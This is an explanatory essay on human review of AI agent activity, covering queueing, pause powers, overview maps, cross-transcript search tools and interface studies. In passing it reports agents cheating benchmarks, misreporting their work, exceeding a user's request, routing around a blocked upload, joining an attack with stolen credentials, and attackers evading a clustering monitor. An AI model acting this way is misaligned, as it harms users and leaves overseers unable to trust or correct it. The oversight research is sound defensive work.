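European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans need the second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but were told to turn on the software's marks around suspicious areas only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

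*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate matters because screening can appear to improve by finding more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble.

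| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

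Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher, but it does not establish that the rate was lower.

Radiologists in MASAI's AI group also had the scores and the marks, so the trial did not purely test one reader against two. The researchers showed the scores to make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The radiologists did not simply follow the software, since they had instructions to recall women with the highest scores (about 1% of scans) unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

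Assigning the second reader by score can also put them on the wrong scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. MASAI's rule would have given the rest a single reader. A newer version of the software gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but not to more of the ones they had missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high AI score goes to a consensus meeting even if both passed it. This helps catch cancers that both radiologists missed, but they still have to read every scan.

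Giving second readings to high-scoring cases probably works for agents too. At the high threshold in the example month, 60 of the 160 alerts are harmful. If the first reader recognises 90% of those and marks no harmless alerts as harmful, she closes 106 alerts as harmless, six of them wrongly. If a second reader catches half of her mistakes, each second reading has a 2.8% chance of finding a harmful session, compared with about 0.3% for reading a new alert from below the threshold. So rereading the closed alerts should come first. The second reader should not see the first reader's reasons.

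Two readers of agent transcripts may often disagree, though. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement on how risky 125 agent actions were, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Someone would need time to settle these disagreements, for example in consensus meetings like MASAI's.

Much else about the trial does not apply to agent review. A radiologist read every scan at least once, while agent reviewers in the example month open 500 sessions out of a million. MASAI therefore supports shifting human effort towards high-scoring cases, but not leaving low-scoring ones unread. Cancer was also far more common in the trial than harm is in the example. Biopsies and a cancer registry eventually revealed most of the trial's mistakes, but agent review has no equivalent. Some agents also try to hide the evidence, a problem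 the trial did not have.

### Matching cases to people

Reviewers differ in what they are good at. Suppose Ana judges 95% of password alerts and 90% of account alerts correctly, while Ben judges 70% and 85% correctly. Ana is better at both, but if the two kinds are equally common and each reviewer can take only half of the alerts, she should take the password alerts and leave the account alerts to Ben. Together they would be right 90% of the time, compared with 85% with random assignment.

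*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best rule always gives each reviewer a "shadow price" for their time and assigns each case to the person with the highest expected accuracy minus that price. If Ana's price is 15 percentage points and Ben's is zero, she scores 80 against his 70 on passwords, so those cases go to her. She scores 75 against his 85 on accounts, so those go to him.

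Fraud teams also have to decide which analyst reviews each case. According to *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset, cases go to analysts at random if there is no assignment method. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues trained a model on past verdicts to predict how likely each analyst was to judge a case correctly. A second program then assigned each batch of cases within everyone's workload limit. In tests with nine simulated analysts and an automated classifier, mistakes cost between 9% and 19% less than with random assignment in five of six scenarios, and there was no clear difference in the sixth. Real analysts might be harder to predict, especially when harm is so rare that most of them have judged only a few harmful cases.

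Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make her look worse than the other analysts. They suggest assigning everyone some cases at random, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining the system.

Specialisation can increase delays. If Ana and Ben have separate queues, and each receives 24 alerts a day and can handle 25, the average alert takes a day to clear. If they share one queue that receives 48 alerts a day, it takes about half a day, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. A sensible compromise is to send alerts to specialists at first, and let anyone take an alert that has waited too long. Urgent alerts should go to whoever is free, unless that person would probably get them wrong.

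### Authority to stop an agent

A reviewer who sees that an agent is about to delete backups needs the power to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists several such powers: stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, taking away access to a tool and rolling back actions that have not yet taken full effect. If a tier 1 reviewer has to escalate before anyone can use these powers, the wait in the second queue adds to the wait in the first.

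Reviewers need less certainty to pause an agent than to close a customer's account, because a pause is easy to reverse. If a needless pause costs $50 and a justified one prevents $10,000 of damage, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that it is justified exceeds 0.5%. If closing an account by mistake costs $5,000 and closing it rightly prevents the same $10,000, the reviewer should be at least one-third sure. Tier 1 reviewers should therefore be able to pause an agent on their own, but leave lasting penalties to tier 2.

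A pause also changes the order of the queue. Suspending the deletion of the backups might take a minute and would remove the 30-minute deadline, so the reviewer could turn to the customer data and investigate the deletion later. But the agent's user would then be waiting, and a reviewer who pauses agents freely will build up a second queue of stalled work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that each flag must link to the state that the escalation paused, which would spare reviewers from having to work out where the agent had got to. It presents the benefit for human attention as a design claim, not a measured result.

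Pausing an agent at the wrong moment can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so the software should let it finish a group of linked changes or undo them, unless the changes are themselves dangerous. The organisation also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a paused session in time. An agent waiting to edit a draft could reasonably continue after an hour, but one waiting to delete backups should stay paused until somebody reviews the session.

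## Overview screens that show where to look

A queue shows reviewers one alert at a time and leaves out sessions that no monitor has flagged. If agents in 200 unflagged sessions click on advertisements on the same few websites, nobody working through the queue will notice. Reviewers also need an overview of many sessions at once.

The best-known rule for overview screens comes from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." Shneiderman based the rule on his experience of rediscovering it in several design projects, rather than on an experiment, and called it only a starting point. But reviewers with a million sessions a month would struggle without something like it. Shneiderman thought people could easily browse individual items once they had narrowed a collection to a few dozen. If each zoom narrows the view thirtyfold, a reviewer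 can get from a million sessions to about 37 in three zooms.

At each zoom level, a reviewer has to decide which groups of sessions to open and which to skip. To choose, she needs to know what the sessions in each group did, how many there are, how they differ from the usual ones, and how bad the worst one looks. A screen showing only "250,000 sessions this week, 97% completed" doesn't help her choose. She also has to decide whether 200 sessions are 200 small problems or one large one, and when she has seen enough of a group to move on.

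Shneiderman's list of tasks includes some that designers often forget. Someone who finds an upload to a public site should be able to see every other session that used the same site, retrace her steps, and save a set of sessions as one case for a colleague to take over.

### Summaries of summaries

One way to build an overview is to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, as Anthropic does for agents that operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues have a model summarise every interaction in a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt. A model then reads them together, breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. Its instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples of each.

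The instructions also tell the model to flag overtly harmful behaviour that none of the tiers describes. It did so when users tried to buy precursors and components for explosives.

Anthropic staff checked the summaries of single interactions against the originals, some of which came from customers and some from internal tests in which staff played attackers. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. A summary passed if it was at least "mostly" accurate or complete, which allowed for minor flaws.

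These figures show little about whether summaries capture rare harm. In the example month, 2% of summaries would be 20,000, but only 100 sessions are harmful, so 98% of summaries could be complete even if those for all 100 harmful sessions left out the harm. A random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 10% chance of including any harmful session. The internal tests presumably added some harmful cases, but Sumers and colleagues give only one overall figure. A separate completeness figure for summaries of harmful interactions would be more useful.

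A summary can also be accurate and still hide the one step that matters. For the invented session in which an agent put customer data on the open internet, a model might write, "Repaired the monthly report, ran the tests and shared the output through a link in the ticket." This leaves out that the link is public and that the agent created it after the internal drive refused the upload.

Summarizing the summaries leaves out even more. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method to study how agents change during training. A model condenses each run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condenses 36 of those summaries to 10,000 tokens in total. That leaves about 280 tokens per run, or roughly 200 words out of 37,500. This may be enough to describe what most runs have in common, but a single strange step in one run could easily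 be lost, and the second summary can't include it if the first left it out.

One easy precaution is to give a user's report the worst tier that any single interaction received, so that 300 harmless interactions don't dilute one bad one. Ordinary software could also copy certain facts into every summary, such as outside websites contacted, files deleted and commands refused, so that a model can't leave them out.

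Summaries of very long transcripts can go badly wrong. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

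The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators had another AI agent look again, it replied that the first reader might have overstated the problem, since the other attacking agents had approved the change.

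METR's chart of the agents' messages per hour by category gives a good overview of when to look, with its peak on the day the attack took off. But a chart with missing data can look as convincing as a complete one. An AI agent missed a large amount of data for an early draft of one chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR still considers using AI to read the transcripts worthwhile, because people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Anyone who relies on such summaries needs a quick way to check them against the transcript.

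### Maps of behaviour

Another approach is to place similar sessions close together on a map. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for conversations with its chatbot. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups conversations whose embeddings are close. A model then titles each group after reading a sample of its conversations. The groups form a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones.

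One of Clio's groups contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio is cheap, at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, though agent sessions are usually much longer.

Large groups can hide rare cases. If five of 5,000 sessions in a group are harmful and the model reads 50 before writing the title, there is only about a 5% chance that those 50 include any of the five, so the title will almost certainly describe only the harmless sessions. Colouring groups by their average suspicion score doesn't help much either. If one session scores 0.95 and the other 4,999 score 0.01, the average is still about 0.01. The map should show the highest score in each group, or the number of sessions above some limit.

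To protect privacy, Clio also normally discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, although Anthropic switches this off for safety investigations. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Hodoscope maps individual actions instead of whole conversations, and highlights what one group of agents does more than others. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built it to find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. It works in four steps:

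1. A model describes each action in about ten words and its likely purpose in about ten more, leaving out file paths and the names of particular projects.
2. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings and arranges them on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
3. For each point on the map, it compares how densely one group's actions cluster there with the average for the other groups.
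4. It colours the areas where the chosen group is overrepresented red. A reviewer clicks on points there to read the original actions.

Written as a formula, the comparison for group g at point p is

difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. An organisation could also compare this week with last week, or new customers with old ones.

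Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a software project. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions in which it browsed the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

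Hodoscope can also list actions for a reviewer to read, in order. It starts with the most distinctive action, then favours distinctive actions that are very different from those already chosen, so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar ones. The table shows how far down the list the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared, averaged over ten runs.

| Test | Share of actions that were misbehaviour | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
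|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% of 940 | 1st | 1st | 6th |
| SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) | 3.3% of 4,006 | 3rd | 4th | 29th |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that only cheating can pass) | 1.1% of 26,375 | 4th | 62nd | 91st |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading in random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, starting with the agent's most frequent kinds of action worked almost as well.

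These savings come from a simulation in which software went down each list until it reached an action that matched a fixed pattern, such as a command that reads the project's history. A person would have to recognise that action as cheating, which is not always easy. Claude Opus 4.6 classified one such command as a routine investigation step and identified the problem only after Zhong and colleagues explained the trick. The researchers needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery, but they know the field and their own tool well.

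The misbehaviour in these tests was also common. If one session in 10,000 is harmful and contains a single harmful step among 110, about one action in 1.1 million is harmful. Even the rarest misbehaviour in the table was more than 10,000 times as common. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off action may not form a visible cluster.

They also acknowledge that the signal weakens when every group misbehaves equally often. If all of a company's agents use public file-sharing sites whenever the internal drive fails, the difference between groups is zero and nothing turns red. A comparison with last year's agents might reveal the habit if those agents didn't have it.

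The short descriptions can also hide harm. Leaving out names lets Hodoscope match the same behaviour across projects, and without the descriptions the first hit on SWE-bench ranked 31st instead of 3rd. But deleting a test database and deleting the live one could both become "Deleted a database / For cleaning up old data" and appear at the same point. The reviewer can open the original command with one click but has no reason to. For safety reviews, the description should keep a rough label for the target, such as "test" or "live" and "internal" or "public".

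Cost limits how much activity an organisation can map this way. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. At that price, mapping a million sessions a month, each with 110 actions, would cost about $325,000 a month. An organisation could reduce the cost by using cheaper models, which worked nearly as well in Zhong and colleagues' tests, or by mapping only a sample. But NIST, the US standards agency, warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour, and a map of a sample has the same limitation.

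### Searching many transcripts together

Some harm arises only when sessions are combined. For example, a user might ask for a script that encrypts every file on a computer in one conversation, and for a web page that demands payment for getting files back in another. Each request could have an innocent purpose, but the script and the web page together make ransomware.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) describes Meerkat, a 2026 system that searches for such combinations. It converts transcripts into embeddings and sorts them into nested clusters. A person writes a rule in plain language, for example that no set of answers may add up to a cyberattack. An AI agent receives the rule, the transcripts and the clusters. It skips clusters that look harmless, reads the suspicious ones closely and compares transcripts with each other. It then lists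 the sets that seem to break the rule and scores each transcript by how likely it is to belong to one.

In the main test, each case hid the six parts of one harmful project among harmless transcripts. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 if all six parts are at the top of the ranking. A random order would score about 0.05 with 120 transcripts and 0.01 with 600.

| Harmful project | Transcripts | Model | Meerkat | Best alternative | Monitor reading one transcript at a time |
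|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Cyber | 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Cyber | 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Cyber | 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
| Biology | 120 | Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Biology | 120 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.10 | 0.25 | – |
| Biology | 600 | Qwen3.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Biology | 600 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.02 | – |

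Meerkat beat the ordinary monitor in all five settings that tested both. With 600 transcripts, the ordinary monitor did no better than chance, as expected when no single transcript reveals the harm.

The case for Meerkat's clusters is much weaker. In six of the table's eight rows, the best alternative was an AI agent that searched the same transcripts without clusters, and in two of those six it did far better than Meerkat. Stein and colleagues write that Meerkat outperformed such agents in every setting, but those two rows contradict that. The table does support letting an agent compare transcripts, with or without clusters.

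The search is also unreliable. On a hard cyber case with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, each run tended either to succeed or to fail outright. One run in ten did better than chance at the lowest reasoning effort, and five in ten did at the highest, which used 13 times as many tokens. Repeating the search would help, but someone would still have to work out which runs to trust.

When one transcript is enough to reveal the harm, searching across many adds little. On TRACE, a collection of coding runs in which some agents cheat, Meerkat beat the ordinary monitor in only five of 12 settings, and by small margins. Such searches are best kept for harm that the ordinary monitor can't detect.

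Meerkat has nevertheless made some useful discoveries in real data. It found that the developers of the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public ranking of command-line agents, had given their agent files containing the answers to at least two tasks. Many of the entry's runs mentioned such files. When Stein and colleagues replaced those runs with the next-best entry's results, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place.

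On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, nearly four times as many cases as earlier audits. NIST had counted four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. But NIST counted only cases where models had found answers online, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition of cheating.

This kind of search can miss a rare case in several ways. If Meerkat puts the encryption script in a cluster about programming and the ransom page in one about web design, the agent may never compare them. The agent may also skip a large cluster that looks harmless but contains one harmful session. It looks only for violations of the rule somebody wrote. Stein and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows how the system groups sessions can make related ones look unrelated, which brought Meerkat's results close to chance.

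### Two hundred harmless clicks

Suppose 200 of a week's 250,000 sessions follow the same pattern. In each, the agent opens an article on one of five small news sites, scrolls down, clicks an advertisement, waits 20 seconds and closes the browser. The person running the agents owns the sites and gets paid for every click.

Each session looks like a test of a web page, so the monitor gives it a score of 0.02. Adding up the account's scores doesn't help, because any customer with 200 ordinary sessions would reach the same total.

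If all 200 sessions come from one account, a reviewer can see the pattern in summaries. A summary of one session might read "Opened a news article and clicked an advertisement; recorded no result". The report on the account would describe 200 advertisement clicks on five sites and no test results, which is odd for somebody who is testing web pages. The reviewer could open three cited sessions and five random ones. Even at 20 minutes each, that takes less than three hours, compared with 67 hours for all 200.

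Suppose the owner spreads the sessions over 20 new accounts. Each report describes ten unremarkable visits to news pages, so the model assigns it the lowest tier of harm. A map may not help at first either, because if 3,000 genuine website tests took place that week, the 200 clicks make up 6% of a large group titled something like "Test buttons and links on websites".

Comparing groups of sessions can reveal rare activity, such as advertisement clicks, if the reviewer chooses the right groups. Suppose new accounts ran 20,000 sessions in a week, 200 of them with advertisement clicks, and older accounts ran 230,000, 23 of them with clicks by genuine advertisers. The rate is then 1% for new accounts and 0.01% for older ones, a hundredfold difference. But if she compares two AI models that the new accounts' owner used equally, she will see no difference. The comparison also fails if the session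 descriptions contain only "clicked a page element".

A search across transcripts also depends on how the organisation selects them. A random batch of 600 would contain, on average, about 0.5 fraudulent sessions. If the software instead collects every session that visited the same website, the 200 sessions fall into five batches of about 40, and the pattern is obvious in each.

Even then, the reviewer can't be certain, because an advertising agency might run similar sessions to check that its clients' advertisements appear. To tell the difference, she needs to know who gets paid for the clicks. No transcript contains that information, and the overview can only show her that she needs to find it.

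### Summaries or scores

Scores have advantages over summaries. Sumers and colleagues describe classifiers, the small models that usually produce such scores, as computationally efficient. Scores are also easier to validate, because an organisation can run a monitor on sessions it already knows to be harmful or harmless and calculate recall and the false positive rate. Summaries are harder to check this way because there is no single correct summary to compare them with.

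The problem is worse for reports on a user's whole activity. Sumers and colleagues say the quality of these reports is harder to measure because they contain more abstract inferences. They calculated precision and recall for the harm tiers, using reviewers' judgments as the standard. But reviewers checked the underlying interactions only if the report seemed to show a violation, so a report that omitted a violation would probably have counted as correct.

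The main argument for summaries is that they can reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. The explosives case supports this, although it is a single example and the behaviour was blatant. The argument was stronger when the alternative was a small classifier trained on a fixed list of harms. An organisation can now have a language model score each session and flag anything alarming, listed or not. The model may still miss a new trick, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the command that read the project's history. Scoring sessions separately also can't show that 200 of them belong together, however good the model is.

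Overviews can also help correct the scores. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each of Clio's groups with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the team found that the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison takes far less work than reviewing conversations one by one, but it treats the model's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal problems that both the model and the classifiers miss.

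Adding each discovery to the monitor's instructions can make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues gave several monitors six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. At a false positive rate of 5%, the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%. GPT-5.4-mini's share fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it focused on cheating like the examples and missed other kinds. An organisation should therefore retest its monitor after every such change.

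Scores should still decide most of the reading order. But in the example month, the last 340 of the 500 reviews may find only one harmful session. Reviewers could spend 100 of those 340 on ten groups that stand out in an overview, opening ten sessions in each. If the remaining harmful sessions are spread evenly, reviewers would miss about 0.3 harmful sessions a month that they would otherwise have found, but finding a single click-fraud ring would uncover many times that number.

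## Moving from a summary to the evidence

An overview helps a reviewer choose which sessions to open, but she still has to find out whether anything harmful happened in them. She has about 20 minutes for each, and a long transcript could take 15 hours to read. The case screen, which she sees after opening a session, therefore has to show the few steps that matter and enough of the record to check them.

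### What the reviewer needs to see

In the invented session with the monthly report, the agent uploaded customer data to a public file-sharing site at step 77. The upload is one line in the transcript, and a reviewer can't judge it from that line alone.

The reviewer needs to see the user's instruction, because the upload would have been fine if the user had asked for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a real case in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. The purchase looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that the user only wanted a search.

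She also needs the steps before and after. In step 75, the internal drive rejected the file, so the agent was working around a block. In step 78, the agent put the public link in the ticket.

Finally, she needs to know what changed outside the transcript, such as whether the link still works and whether anyone has downloaded the file. This information should come from the tools' own records or a fresh check, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) lists such misreporting among failures compiled from Reddit posts. The 73 experienced users surveyed for the paper thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice.

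Most other steps can stay hidden until she asks for them. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled 1,177 steps from 96 runs by web-browsing agents and found that only 25% were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest were mostly page loading, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of information on an approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless without its history. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

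| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Tool call, user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and showed the exact action. It then stated plainly that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and linked to the events that proved this.

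About three quarters of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts may also have helped. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the arrangement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either arrangement. A single sentence may be too short for such cases. If an agent reads a customer list at step 12, compresses it at step 40 and uploads it at step 90, the screen should show all three steps in a row.

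### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft program in which an agent browses the web and runs code while a person supervises.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using the ordinary display, which lists the agent's plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and regular screenshots. Excluding runs that hit the time limit or technical problems, 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna appetizers from a recipe site and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

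In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two. Participants found the display long and repetitive, and some had doubts that they didn't follow up on. One saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

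The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs, all linked to marked-up screenshots. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph with citations. The third, called a specification, listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements of the task, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
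|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Paragraph with citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks for the specification may have been easier. People's written explanations are more informative. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the plan, which can be good overall and still contain one bad step. For the leaked customer file, the flowchart might read "repair report, run tests, upload file, close ticket".

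For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full list of steps. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface | Effect size g (95% interval) |
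|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

### What the effect sizes can support

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the data), with a correction for small samples. People found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means people took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

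The intervals matter more than these labels. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the judgments were independent, although the 22 missed errors came from at most 12 people.

The accuracy result is weaker still. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the other. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 errors with each interface. The difference came from right answers, since people wrongly rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the other. Reliably detecting a difference of four percentage points would take roughly 1,700 judgments per interface, so this study can't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful decline.

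The change in confidence deserves attention despite the small sample. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a right answer had an average confidence of 5.05, compared with 3.64 for those who accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence no longer signaled a wrong answer. A review team that escalates cases when somebody is unsure would therefore send fewer of the missed cases to a second reader.

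Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had written the annotations by hand to follow the agent's own reasoning, so requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks.

The HANSEL study had similar results. Its interface shows the live web pages the agent relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people took an average of 130 seconds to reach correct answers with HANSEL, compared with 168 seconds with the agent's answer and ordinary source links, and their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL, compared with 17 of 28 with ordinary links. Linked evidence therefore seems to make checking faster, but there is little sign yet that it helps people find many more errors.

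### Checks that could not have found the defect

A reviewer can also be busy without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the compulsory checks. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality.

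This gave 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Generic checks, such as rerunning the example in the task or asking the agent to "check" its code, were the biggest reason defects went unfixed. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

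Evaluations should measure reviewers' activity, confidence and detection of defects separately. Participants did extra checking in 92% of the attempts, and in 34 of the 43 attempts where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Successful attempts took longer (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), and participants spent more of that time not typing, though some of the extra time may have gone on repairing the defect. Still, a manager who judged reviewers by their number of clicks would probably reward the wrong ones.

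After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although they did extra checks about as often as before. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but their checks were also better targeted.

A case screen can suggest a check that would settle the question. For the leaked customer file, running the tests again is useless because they passed both before and after the upload. Opening the link in a browser that isn't logged in would show whether anyone can get the file. Ordinary software could do this automatically and record the result. But a check chosen by the monitor may miss the same problems the monitor misses, so the reviewer should be able to run others.

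We can't infer much about agent review from the 39% figure. Dissanayake and colleagues found that success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and their participants were checking whether code worked rather than looking for harm.

### Where citations stop

A link from each claim to its source saves the reviewer from searching the transcript. Transluce offers this in Docent, its software for analysing collections of transcripts. An analyst asks a question, such as why one model does worse than another. The Docent Agent then writes a reading plan that combines database queries with steps in which a language model reads individual transcripts. The final report cites every run behind each claim, and the analyst can open the plan to see how the agent reached a claim.

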